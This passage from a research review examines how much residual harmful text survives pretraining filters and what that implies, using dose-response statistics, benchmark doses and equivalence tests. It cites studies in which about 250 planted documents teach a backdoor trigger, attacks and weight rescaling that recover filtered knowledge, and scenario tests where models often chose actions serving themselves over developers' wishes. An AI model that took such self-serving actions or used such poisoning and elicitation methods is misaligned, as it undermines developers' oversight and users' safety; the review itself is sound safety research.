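Researchers disagree on how stable pretraining is. Van der Wal and colleagues found it largely stable, with similar accuracy across seeds at each model size. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only the initial weights differed. The HellaSwag benchmark and the loss on Wikipedia text were relatively stable. The findings probably differ mostly because the researchers compared different things. Seed noise is small next to the gap between a 14-million-parameter model and a 410-million-parameter one, but it can be as large as the gap between two similar designs of the same size. In low-dose filtering experiments, researchers look for gaps of that smaller kind.

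Van der Wal and colleagues also found that two of 50 runs failed: their training loss spiked and their accuracy fell more than two standard deviations below the average for their size. If 4% of runs fail like this, a curve with five doses and one clean control, each trained once, has a 22% chance of containing at least one failure. Both failures were among the ten largest models, so the rate at larger sizes could be higher. A failed clean control would score too low, which would make the smallest dose seem to have an effect. A failure at a middle dose would make the flat part of the curve look longer. Loss spikes are easy to spot in the training log, so the experimenter can at least retrain that model.

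Researchers can estimate seed noise without more training runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. The variation of a score over the last few checkpoints of a single run predicted the variation between seeds, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. They therefore use checkpoint variation as their measure of noise. On ARC-Challenge, one model's accuracy varied within a range of 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. This measure helps to identify noisy tests, but it can't show that a whole run has gone wrong.

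Another shortcut is to repeat only the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained each model once because of the cost, then estimated the noise by continuing one model from the 90% mark three times on different data. ARC-Challenge scores were 42.7%, 43.4% and 43.2%, a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. That is less than half of the 0.87 points that Madaan and colleagues measured between full runs. The models and data differ, but we would expect three runs that share 90% of their training to resemble each other.

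The spread makes the 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues report less certain. If they trained one model per setting, used all 3,668 WMDP questions, and two runs near chance agree on answers only as often as independent guessers would, the standard error of each score is almost 0.8 points instead of 0.4. The 95% range for the reduction then widens to about 12% to 54%, so the filter would still have had an effect, but the size of that effect would be very uncertain.

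#### When runs fall into two groups

Averaging over seeds can hide a jump in the curve or create a false one. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied models trained on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. Across random seeds, the results fell into separate groups instead of spreading around an average. They stayed clustered when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

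If knowledge from a residual behaved like this, each run would either learn a fact or not, and a larger residual would raise the share of runs that learn it. The average would rise smoothly even though no single model improved gradually. Experimenters should therefore plot every run, not just the average. At a residual level where half of all models learn the fact, there is a one-in-four chance that three runs all agree, which would make the result look certain.

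Souly and colleagues trained 24 models, across all sizes and seeds, with 100 planted documents each, and the trigger failed in every one. If the trigger has the same chance of working in each model, that chance is below about 12% with 95% confidence. This is strong evidence that 100 documents rarely teach the trigger, but a developer who trains one very expensive model might want a much lower upper bound.

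### Designs of the filtering and planting experiments

The table lists how many times each study pretrained a model at each dose, and whether it included a model or group of texts with a dose of zero.

| Study | Pretraining runs per dose | Doses | Zero dose | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, Spanish | Not stated | Missed shares from 0% to 100% | Yes | Loss |
| Rathi and Radford | 1 per plotted point | 3–50% of tokens removed; flipped labels | No | Loss; quizzes and free text at 1.8 billion parameters |
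| Glarou and Jaggi | 1, with 3 fine-tuning seeds | No filter, document filter, token filter | No | Loss, relearning cost |
| Chen and colleagues | Not stated | No filter and several thresholds | No | Accuracy on WMDP |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 1 | No filter and three strengths | No | Accuracy, fine-tuning attacks |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 | 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 copies in one model | Yes | Loss, accuracy, exact continuation |
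| Von Arx and Dieudonné | 1 | 1 to 128 copies in one model | Base model, for screening | Probability of a 32-token stretch, with a cut-off |
| Souly and colleagues | 3 | 100, 250 and 500 documents | No | Perplexity, with a cut-off |
| Verma and colleagues | Existing models | Natural image counts | Concepts with no images | Similarity of images |

Studies that filter natural text are the closest to what developers do, but they have the weakest designs for finding a threshold. They have no clean control and usually one run per dose, and the exact dose is unknown. The planting studies use known doses, but only Souly and colleagues report repeated runs.

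### Fitting both shapes to the same data

Experimenters have tended to fit only the kind of curve they expected. The formula search that Souly and colleagues used for their fine-tuning runs could only return smooth curves, and the change-point algorithm for the image thresholds could only return jumps. A fair comparison fits both kinds to the same scores. Two simple candidates are

- smooth: score = a + b × log₁₀(1 + D/d)
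- threshold: score = a up to T documents, and a + b × log₁₀(D/T) above T

The parameter a is the clean control's score, b is the gain per tenfold increase at high doses, and d or T sets the dose where the rise begins. Both curves have three parameters, so neither fits better just because it is more flexible. Both can also include the zero dose, which an ordinary log-linear fit has to leave out. Without a clean control, the data don't determine a, and almost any low score could be taken as the floor.

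Suppose the developer in the invented example trains one model at each of 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 documents, and the scores land exactly on the true smooth curve, a closer match than any real experiment would give. The best-fitting threshold curve then has T at about 55 documents and gains 1.8 points per tenfold increase in documents. It misses none of the five scores by more than 0.2 points, while the noise in each score is 1.2 points, so no statistical criterion could distinguish the two curves on these data.

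An estimate of T is of little use without an interval. To get one, the developer tries many values of T, refits a and b for each, and keeps every T that fits almost as well as the best one. For a 95% interval, the usual rule is to keep each T whose sum of squared errors, divided by the noise variance, is less than 3.84 above the minimum. In the example, the interval runs from less than one document to about 5,500. Reporting "a threshold at 55 documents" would be misleading, because the experiment can't locate a threshold and the example doesn't have one.

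With several runs per dose, the developer can also estimate the interval by resampling whole training runs with replacement and refitting the curve each time. Resampling only the test questions would leave out the seed noise. As with the image thresholds, the relevant figure is the spread of the fitted values, not the standard error of their average.

#### Doses where the curves differ

The most useful doses to test next are those where the two fitted curves are furthest apart. In the example, the curves nearly coincide at all five doses the developer has tested. Below 100,000 documents, the gap is largest at the supposed threshold, where the smooth curve has risen by 0.4 points and the threshold curve has not risen. Another run at 10,000 documents would barely help tell them apart.

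The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. The table gives the number at each dose, with an equal number of clean controls, for an 80% chance of detecting that the score is above the floor. The last column also assumes that runs differ in what they actually know, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. This is a cautious figure because it is roughly the whole spread Madaan and colleagues found on ARC-Challenge.

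| Residual documents | True rise | Runs per dose, guessing noise only | Runs per dose, with seed differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.0 points | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 6 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 64 | 92 |

If the developer already knows the size of the noise, six to eight runs at 1,000 documents and the same number of clean controls would be enough to refute a threshold above 1,000. A developer who has to estimate the noise from the same runs would need slightly more.

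To distinguish the smooth curve from the closest threshold curve, the developer would have to detect the 0.4-point gap between them near 55 documents, which would take about 155 training runs at that dose and 155 clean controls. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about five days to train on 128 processors, so training 310 of them on the same machines would take more than four years.

A better test changes this more than a larger budget does. With the paired continuous score from the earlier table, about eight runs at 55 documents and eight clean controls would be enough if question noise were the only problem. A better test doesn't shrink seed differences, so the developer would need more runs if the models really differed in what they knew. When several doses are compared with the same clean control, it also helps to repeat the control more often than each dose, because its error enters every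 comparison. With four doses, the best split is about twice as many clean controls as runs at each dose.

Planting several invented subjects in one model at different doses would save even more runs, and the subjects would share a seed, as Hubble's texts do. The subjects would have to be equally hard to learn, or each would have to appear at every dose across a set of models. In either case, training on one must not give the model information about the others.

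Even the best of these designs only narrows the range in which a threshold could lie. However many runs there are, a smooth curve with a small enough slope near zero fits the data as well as a threshold curve. Toxicologists face the same problem and often estimate a benchmark dose instead of a threshold. This is the dose that produces an effect of a chosen size.

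## Whether any nonzero residual supports a claim that a model lacks the knowledge

A developer who releases a filtered model could make four claims: that it scores at chance on a named test, that nobody can prompt it into using the knowledge, that it relearns the subject no faster than a clean control, or that it could not help with the harmful task. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a residual small enough to support one claim may be too large to support another.

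### Four claims and the evidence for each

To show that a model scores at chance, a developer has to know what a model without the knowledge would score on the same test. That score should come from a clean control rather than the 25% expected from guessing, because questions can contain shortcuts, as the weapons questions do. The claim that a model scores at chance covers only the questions in the test.

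Ordinary prompts can fail to elicit knowledge that a better prompt would. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained image generators on up to about eight million images and varied the share of unsafe ones, such as violence and nudity, from 0% to 9.6%. When they asked for harmless pictures, about 1% of the output was unsafe, whatever the share in training. When they used adversarial prompts, the unsafe output rose to 18.3% for the model trained on no flagged images and 29.2% for the model trained on the most. Tests with only ordinary prompts would therefore have missed the residual's effect.

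O'Brien and colleagues tried several attacks on their models, whose pretraining data had been filtered for weapons content. They put 16 solved questions in the prompt and used 32 practice questions to find changes to the models' internal activity that produced correct answers. These changes worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the changes made the models better at guessing. A developer would have to attack a clean control model in the same way to tell better guessing from hidden knowledge.

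A claim about relearning also needs a clean control, because the speed of relearning depends partly on things unrelated to knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rescaled some attention weights in the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing any output. The rescaled unfiltered model then learned more slowly from fine-tuning than the original filtered model. Its held-out accuracy at the end of the attack was 42.7%, compared with 60.0% without rescaling and 45.3% for the original filtered model. Rescaling the filtered model sped up its learning, and it reached 54.0%. An attacker can rescale weights too, so a fair comparison gives each model the fastest-learning settings the developer can find.

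The claim that matters most to the public is that a model could not help with the harmful task, and a quiz is far from enough to prove it. O'Brien and colleagues note that causing biological harm may take other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools. A developer would need trials in which people or AI agents attempt a safe stand-in for the task, some with the filtered model, some with the unfiltered one and some with only a search engine. A model that scores above chance on a quiz could still be no help in these trials if it knows isolated facts but can't plan, and a model that scores at chance could still help if its users give it the right documents.

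### The case that no residual is safe

One position is that a developer can never claim a model lacks the knowledge while any target text remains. Its supporters can point to curves that are steepest near zero. When Rathi and Radford flipped the labels of their medical classifier, small increases in error did the most harm when the error rate was low. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, the unsafe share of generated images rose from 16.6% with no flagged training images to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, or 3.3 points per percentage point of dose. Between doses of 5% and 9.6%, it rose by only 0.2 points per percentage point. The share at 0.6% was between those at 0% and 1.2%, so the curve had no flat stretch down to that dose. A second training seed reproduced the rates at 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% to within 0.4 points.

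The other supporting argument is that the tests are weak. They cannot distinguish an effect below their detection limit from no effect, so a model that scores at chance may still have learned a little from every document the filter missed.

Both arguments are sound, but neither shows that a small residual gives a model usable knowledge. The lowest nonzero dose in the image experiment, 0.6%, is about 48,000 pictures in a corpus of eight million, far more than a handful. A curve without a threshold can also include effects too small to matter. In the chess formula that Marosi and Antal derived, the last 0.1% of the examples moves the log odds by 0.06, enough to raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 51.5%. If any effect counts as knowledge, a filter with 90% recall and one with 99.99% recall both fail, and the developer can't say which is better.

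### No-effect levels and benchmark doses

Toxicologists have worked on this problem for decades. Their traditional measure is the no observed adverse effect level, the highest dose in a study at which the animals show no significant harm compared with untreated ones. Perversely, using fewer animals makes harm harder to detect and so raises the reported level.

The statistician Kenny Crump proposed the benchmark dose as a remedy in 1984. The experimenter chooses an effect size in advance, fits a curve to the data from all the doses, and reports the dose at which the curve reaches that effect, along with its lower confidence limit. A weaker study has a wider confidence interval and therefore a lower, more cautious limit. The European Food Safety Authority recommends the benchmark dose over the no-effect level, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published technical guidance on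 calculating it in 2012.

The table applies both measures to the invented curve, on which D residual documents raise a four-option score by 2 × log₁₀(1 + D/100) points. The developer trains one model at each of 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 documents. The chosen effect is a two-point rise, which corresponds to knowing about 2.7% of the answers. The true dose for this effect is 900 documents. For the last column, the measured scores lie exactly on the curve, and the developer knows the curve's shape and estimates only its starting level and slope.

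| Questions in the test | Most likely no-effect level | Lower limit of the benchmark dose |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100,000 documents | 250 documents |
| 1,273 | 1,000 | 420 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 710 |

With 300 questions, the developer would probably report no effect at any dose, including a dose more than 100 times too high. The benchmark dose errs on the safe side, and its limit rises towards the true value as the test improves.

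A benchmark dose also avoids the question of whether the curve has a threshold. In this example, the smooth curve reaches a two-point rise at 900 documents. The closest threshold curve, which no feasible experiment could distinguish from the smooth one, reaches it at about 710, so the two benchmark doses are similar.

Toxicologists' way of measuring effects also works well for test scores. For an effect that an animal either shows or doesn't, the EPA uses extra risk, the share of otherwise healthy animals that the dose harms. On a four-option test, the same formula is (score − 25) / (100 − 25), which is the share of answers the model knows. The EPA's standard level of 10% extra risk would correspond to a score 7.5 points above chance. That is probably far too much for weapons knowledge, so a developer would have to choose and justify a stricter level.

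Other parts of the toxicological method carry over badly. Toxicologists measure their doses, whereas estimates of the residual in *Deep Ignorance* differ by a factor of at least five. They also test dozens of animals at each dose. Filtering studies usually train one model, and extra test questions can't make up for missing training runs. To get from an animal study to a safe human dose, toxicologists typically divide by ten for the difference between animals and people and by another ten for differences among people. Nobody has the data to set a similar factor for the difference between a model with one billion parameters and one with a trillion, or between planted documents and the ones a real filter misses.

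The EPA's default method for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA is also less cautious here than it looks. It assumes no threshold and draws a straight line from the benchmark dose down to zero. The line overstates the risk if the true curve bends upward, but it understates the risk on the invented curve, which is steepest at zero, as several filtering curves seem to be. At 90 documents the line gives a rise of 0.2 points, while the invented curve rises by almost 0.6.

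### A bounded claim with a margin fixed in advance

A developer can more practically claim a limit on the model's knowledge than claim that the knowledge is absent. The claim would be that the filtered model scores at most some margin above the clean control on a named test, under named attacks. Statisticians call the method for testing such a claim equivalence testing. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies it to models compressed to use less computing power, and explains that failing to find a difference is not evidence of equivalence, because a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests to show that the difference is within a margin in both directions. For a filtered model only the upper limit matters, since scoring below the clean control is not a problem.

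The developer adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured difference to get a 95% upper limit, and the claim holds if this limit is below the margin. For an 80% chance of success when the two models are equally ignorant, the margin must be at least 2.49 standard errors. With 1,273 four-option questions and independent guessing, that is 4.3 points. A margin of two points requires about 5,800 questions. If the filtered model has learned enough to score 0.6 points higher, showing that it is within two points requires about 12,000 questions.

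The *Deep Ignorance* models show how much such a claim depends on the test. The strictly filtered model scored 24.4% on 1,076 cloze questions, with an upper limit of 26.6%. If a model without the knowledge would score 25%, the filtered model kept at most 14% of the unfiltered model's score above chance. On the robust multiple-choice questions, it scored 35.4%, with an upper limit of 38.1%. Against the same 25% baseline, it could have kept up to 73%. Shortcuts in the questions may explain most of the gap, but a developer can't subtract their effect without a clean control. Neither limit accounts for variation between training runs.

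For a dangerous subject, the equivalence margin should depend on how much knowledge would make a difference to someone trying to cause harm. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, notes that unlearning researchers usually judge similarity by eye and seem not to have used equivalence tests. It sets a margin of five percentage points in advance, just above the 3 to 4 points by which results varied between seeds, and describes this margin as smaller than any difference that would matter to an attacker. Setting the margin in advance is good practice because it prevents researchers from choosing one that their results happen to meet. But tying the margin to the noise has the same flaw as the no-effect level, because a noisier experiment gets a wider margin.

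That amount is hard to express as an average score. A margin of two points on the 1,273 biology questions allows the model to know the answers to about 34 of them. The model is harmless if these are scattered facts about the history of disease research, but it may not be if they are the steps of one procedure. A developer could ask experts to mark the critical questions beforehand and set a much stricter limit for them, preferably with free-text answers, which are hard to guess. The claim would still cover only the knowledge the experts thought to test.

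### Auditing a corpus for 250 documents

A developer could also try to prove that the residual is below a dose that experiments have found harmless. The obvious candidate comes from Souly and colleagues, whose trigger failed with 100 planted documents and worked with 250. A developer with a corpus of 100 million documents might then try to show that it contains at most 250 target documents, or 2.5 in a million.

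The developer draws n documents at random and labels them. If a fraction p of the corpus is target text, the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). It falls to 5% when pn is 3, so a clean sample gives a 95% upper limit of

p = 3/n

To bring this down to 2.5 in a million, the developer needs to check 1.2 million documents and find no target documents. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take 10,000 hours.

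The corpus also has to contain far fewer than 250 target documents to have a good chance of passing. If it contains 100, the sample will include at least one of them 70% of the time. The residual has to be below about 19 documents for an 80% chance that the sample contains none. If the sample contains one target document, the limit rises to 4.74/n, and the developer has to sample 1.9 million documents to support the same claim.

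All of this assumes a perfect labeller. One that recognises 80% of the target documents raises the required sample to 1.5 million, if it does equally well on the documents the filter missed. It probably does worse on those, because they are the hard cases, and a labeller similar to the filter will miss the same ones. For example, Friedrich and colleagues built their clean training set from 7.85 million images that one safety classifier had passed, so an audit with that classifier would have found nothing in a sample of any size. Yet at least two of three other classifiers flagged 1.0% of the images, about 78,000, as unsafe.

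The size of the audit also depends on whether the number of residual documents matters or their share of the corpus. If the limit is a fixed number, the sample has to grow with the corpus. *Deep Ignorance* used about 410 million web documents, and showing that at most 250 of them are target text would take a random sample of 4.9 million documents with no target text in it. If the limit is a share, the same sample size is enough for any corpus. The image experiment suggests that the share matters more. A set of 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output when it made up 1.2% of the corpus and 26.2% when it made up 9.6%. A corpus one-eighth the size with the same 1.2% share led to 21.5%, which was not significantly different from 20.6%. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on smaller corpora saw each picture more often. To test whether this mattered, Friedrich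 and colleagues trained a model with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long, and unsafe output only rose from 18.4% to 18.8%.

Testing the filter takes less labelling than testing the corpus. If the corpus originally held about one million target documents, a residual of 250 is a missed share of 0.025%. The developer could mix 12,000 known target documents into the corpus before filtering, and if the filter caught every one, the 95% upper limit on the missed share would be 3/12,000, or 0.025%. This would take a hundredth of the labelling needed to test the corpus. However, the known documents have to be as hard to recognise as the natural ones, and the number of target documents in the original corpus is itself an estimate. O'Brien and colleagues' recall figure of 98% illustrates the first problem, because most of their test documents were papers like those that had supplied the filter's blocked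 terms.

### Knowledge from a corpus without target text

Some researchers doubt that even a residual of zero would show that a model lacks the knowledge. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a model could infer a censored fact from hints scattered across many documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to state the distances between places, five of which had code names such as "City 50337". One of the five was Paris, but no document named it, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. After about 5,000 examples for each place, the model could often say which country the city was in and what people eat there, without seeing any of the distances in its prompt. In other tasks, models learned the bias of a coin from individual flips and the definition of a function from input-output pairs.

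Treutlein and colleagues also found that this ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models learning complicated structures, and they left open how much it matters in practice. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, so the ability may improve as models become more capable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also describes models that use facts stated earlier in training to make inferences about examples they see later.

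The experiment differs from training on a filtered corpus in two ways. Every training example was a hint, and there were thousands for each place. The model also already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it, whereas a developer who removes virology hopes that the model has no such knowledge to connect hints to. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether dangerous abilities can arise from text that a filter approves, how much such text it would take, and how the answer changes with scale.

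The image experiment measures this more directly. A model trained with no flagged images still produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of the prompts, most of which were adversarial. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that all four of their classifiers called safe, the share fell to 13.6%. In smaller corpora of equal size, the stricter filter lowered it from 15.3% to 13.8%. Missed images therefore explain only a minority of the original residual. They think the models assemble unsafe pictures from parts that are individually safe, as someone who can draw a person and a wound can draw a wounded person. Some of the residual also came from the text encoder, a separate model, trained elsewhere, that turns the prompt into numbers. Replacing it with one trained to ignore unsafe content lowered the share to 9.6%.

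If a developer filters one corpus and then attaches a component trained on another, the residual in the first corpus no longer indicates what knowledge the system has. Many commercial systems contain such components.

Later training can reduce the benefit as well. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers called safe, the unsafe share for the cleanest model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest the model became better at making realistic pictures. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, so this effect may be specific to images, or to abilities a model can assemble from general skills.

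GPT-2 picked up French from stray phrases in English documents, which partly supports this argument and partly supports the case against accepting any residual. Counting tokens instead of documents would have revealed the residual French, but it wouldn't help when a model infers facts from retained text.

A model may learn from words it never has to predict. Loss masking leaves medical words in the input. In Rathi and Radford's relearning test, the model trained with loss masking needed three times as many fine-tuning tokens as the unlearned model, while the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. The masked model had probably learned to use medical words as context.

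*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* shows mathematically that if a developer trains only on safe text, and the harmful text is an independent sample, the model's parameters contain no information about that sample. But the parameters can still contain knowledge from the safe text that helps with the harmful task. A perfect filter therefore guarantees only that the model did not memorize particular documents, and the model may still be able to do what those documents describe.

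Filtering can still be useful. The level of the clean control depends on what a model learns from retained text, and a developer can measure it with any of the tests. If the clean control can already do the harmful task, reducing the residual further won't help, and the developer has to remove neighbouring subjects or rely on other safeguards. A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the documents for the model could often read them without it. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to work through the subject at length in writing, which makes misuse easier for a monitoring system to spot. This helps only if someone is monitoring the model, so it doesn't apply to models that people run on their own computers.

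### Whether larger models need cleaner data

Researchers disagree on whether a residual that is safe for a small model is also safe for a large one. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate classifiers. They infer from the trigger experiments that the number of documents needed to influence a model stays about the same as models grow.

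The 250 documents that were enough to teach the trigger contained 420,000 tokens. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trains on about 36 billion tokens. If 1% of these are target text, the filter can miss at most about 0.12% of that text to keep the residual below 420,000 tokens. A model with 180 billion parameters, trained at the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, trains on 3.6 trillion tokens, so the filter can miss only about 0.0012%. This argument assumes that subjects such as medicine or virology are learned the way triggers are, but nobody has shown that a fixed number of documents teaches a subject to models of every size.

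Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from a few documents the filter missed or a few examples in its prompt. They call this "U-shaped" scaling and recommend experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

The relearning results are also inconclusive. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of fine-tuning needed for relearning did not grow with model size after document filtering and grew slightly after token filtering. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning as a proportion of their pretraining. When Friedrich and colleagues tripled the size of their image model, its unsafe output barely changed, going from 16.6% to 16.3% with no flagged images in the training data and from 20.6% to 19.7% with the natural share of them.

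Researchers disagree partly because they compare different things. Rathi and Radford compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, but someone worried about misuse wants to know what the filtered model can do. Suppose a small unfiltered model answers 10% of a set of open questions and its filtered version 1%, while a large unfiltered model answers 80% and its filtered version 4%. The ratio of unfiltered to filtered scores is 10 for the small models and 20 for the large ones, so the filter looks twice as effective at the larger size, but the large filtered model answers four times as many questions as the small filtered one.

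Even those four numbers wouldn't show the cause. The large filtered model may answer more questions because it learned more from the missed text or because it inferred more from everything else. Only the first possibility supports the view that larger models need cleaner data. An experimenter could separate the two by training a clean control at each size and measuring how far the filtered model scores above it. The Spanish corpus would be a good starting point because its labels are exact, though the children's stories would soon be too few for larger models. None of the scaling experiments on medical text has a clean control, so they can't separate the two causes at any size.

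### Knowledge of people and of AI

Counting the residual requires knowing which text is about the subject, and for some subjects this is nearly impossible. A developer might want a model that knows little about how to manipulate people, but novels, advertisements, advice columns and court reports all show what persuades or frightens people. To train a control model without such text, the developer would have to remove most human writing.

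Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran into a milder form of the problem with text about AI. They suspected that stories and articles about dangerous AI teach models to behave dangerously when they act as an AI assistant. To test this, they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter. The filter used a blocklist to find general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the main pretraining data and removed most discussion of AI but left basic knowledge of it in place.

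The models then faced scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI at the expense of what its developers wanted. On questions drawn from articles, the unfiltered model chose that action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On questions drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%. The error bars show variation across eight versions of the prompt, not across repeated training runs, but the gaps are large.

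The meaning of a zero residual is unclear here. The blocklist can't catch a story about a scheming butler, which may teach a model as much about self-interest as a story about a scheming robot. The score also has no natural floor. A model that picked at random would choose the bad action 50% of the time, more often than even the unfiltered model did. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This pattern fits the image models, where nudity and sexual content in the output rose steadily with the dose, but hateful imagery and self-harm showed no clear relation to it.

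Adding text had a larger effect than removing it. When Tice and colleagues left the corpus unfiltered and added invented documents in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the training data, bad choices fell from 45% to 9% on the article questions. They fell from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, for which the researchers had written no documents. Combining the filter with the added documents gave results comparable to adding them alone. The added documents reduced bad choices even though the amount of harmful text in the corpus stayed about the same. For behaviour of this kind, a safe residual can't depend only on the target text, because that text's effect depends on the rest of the training data.
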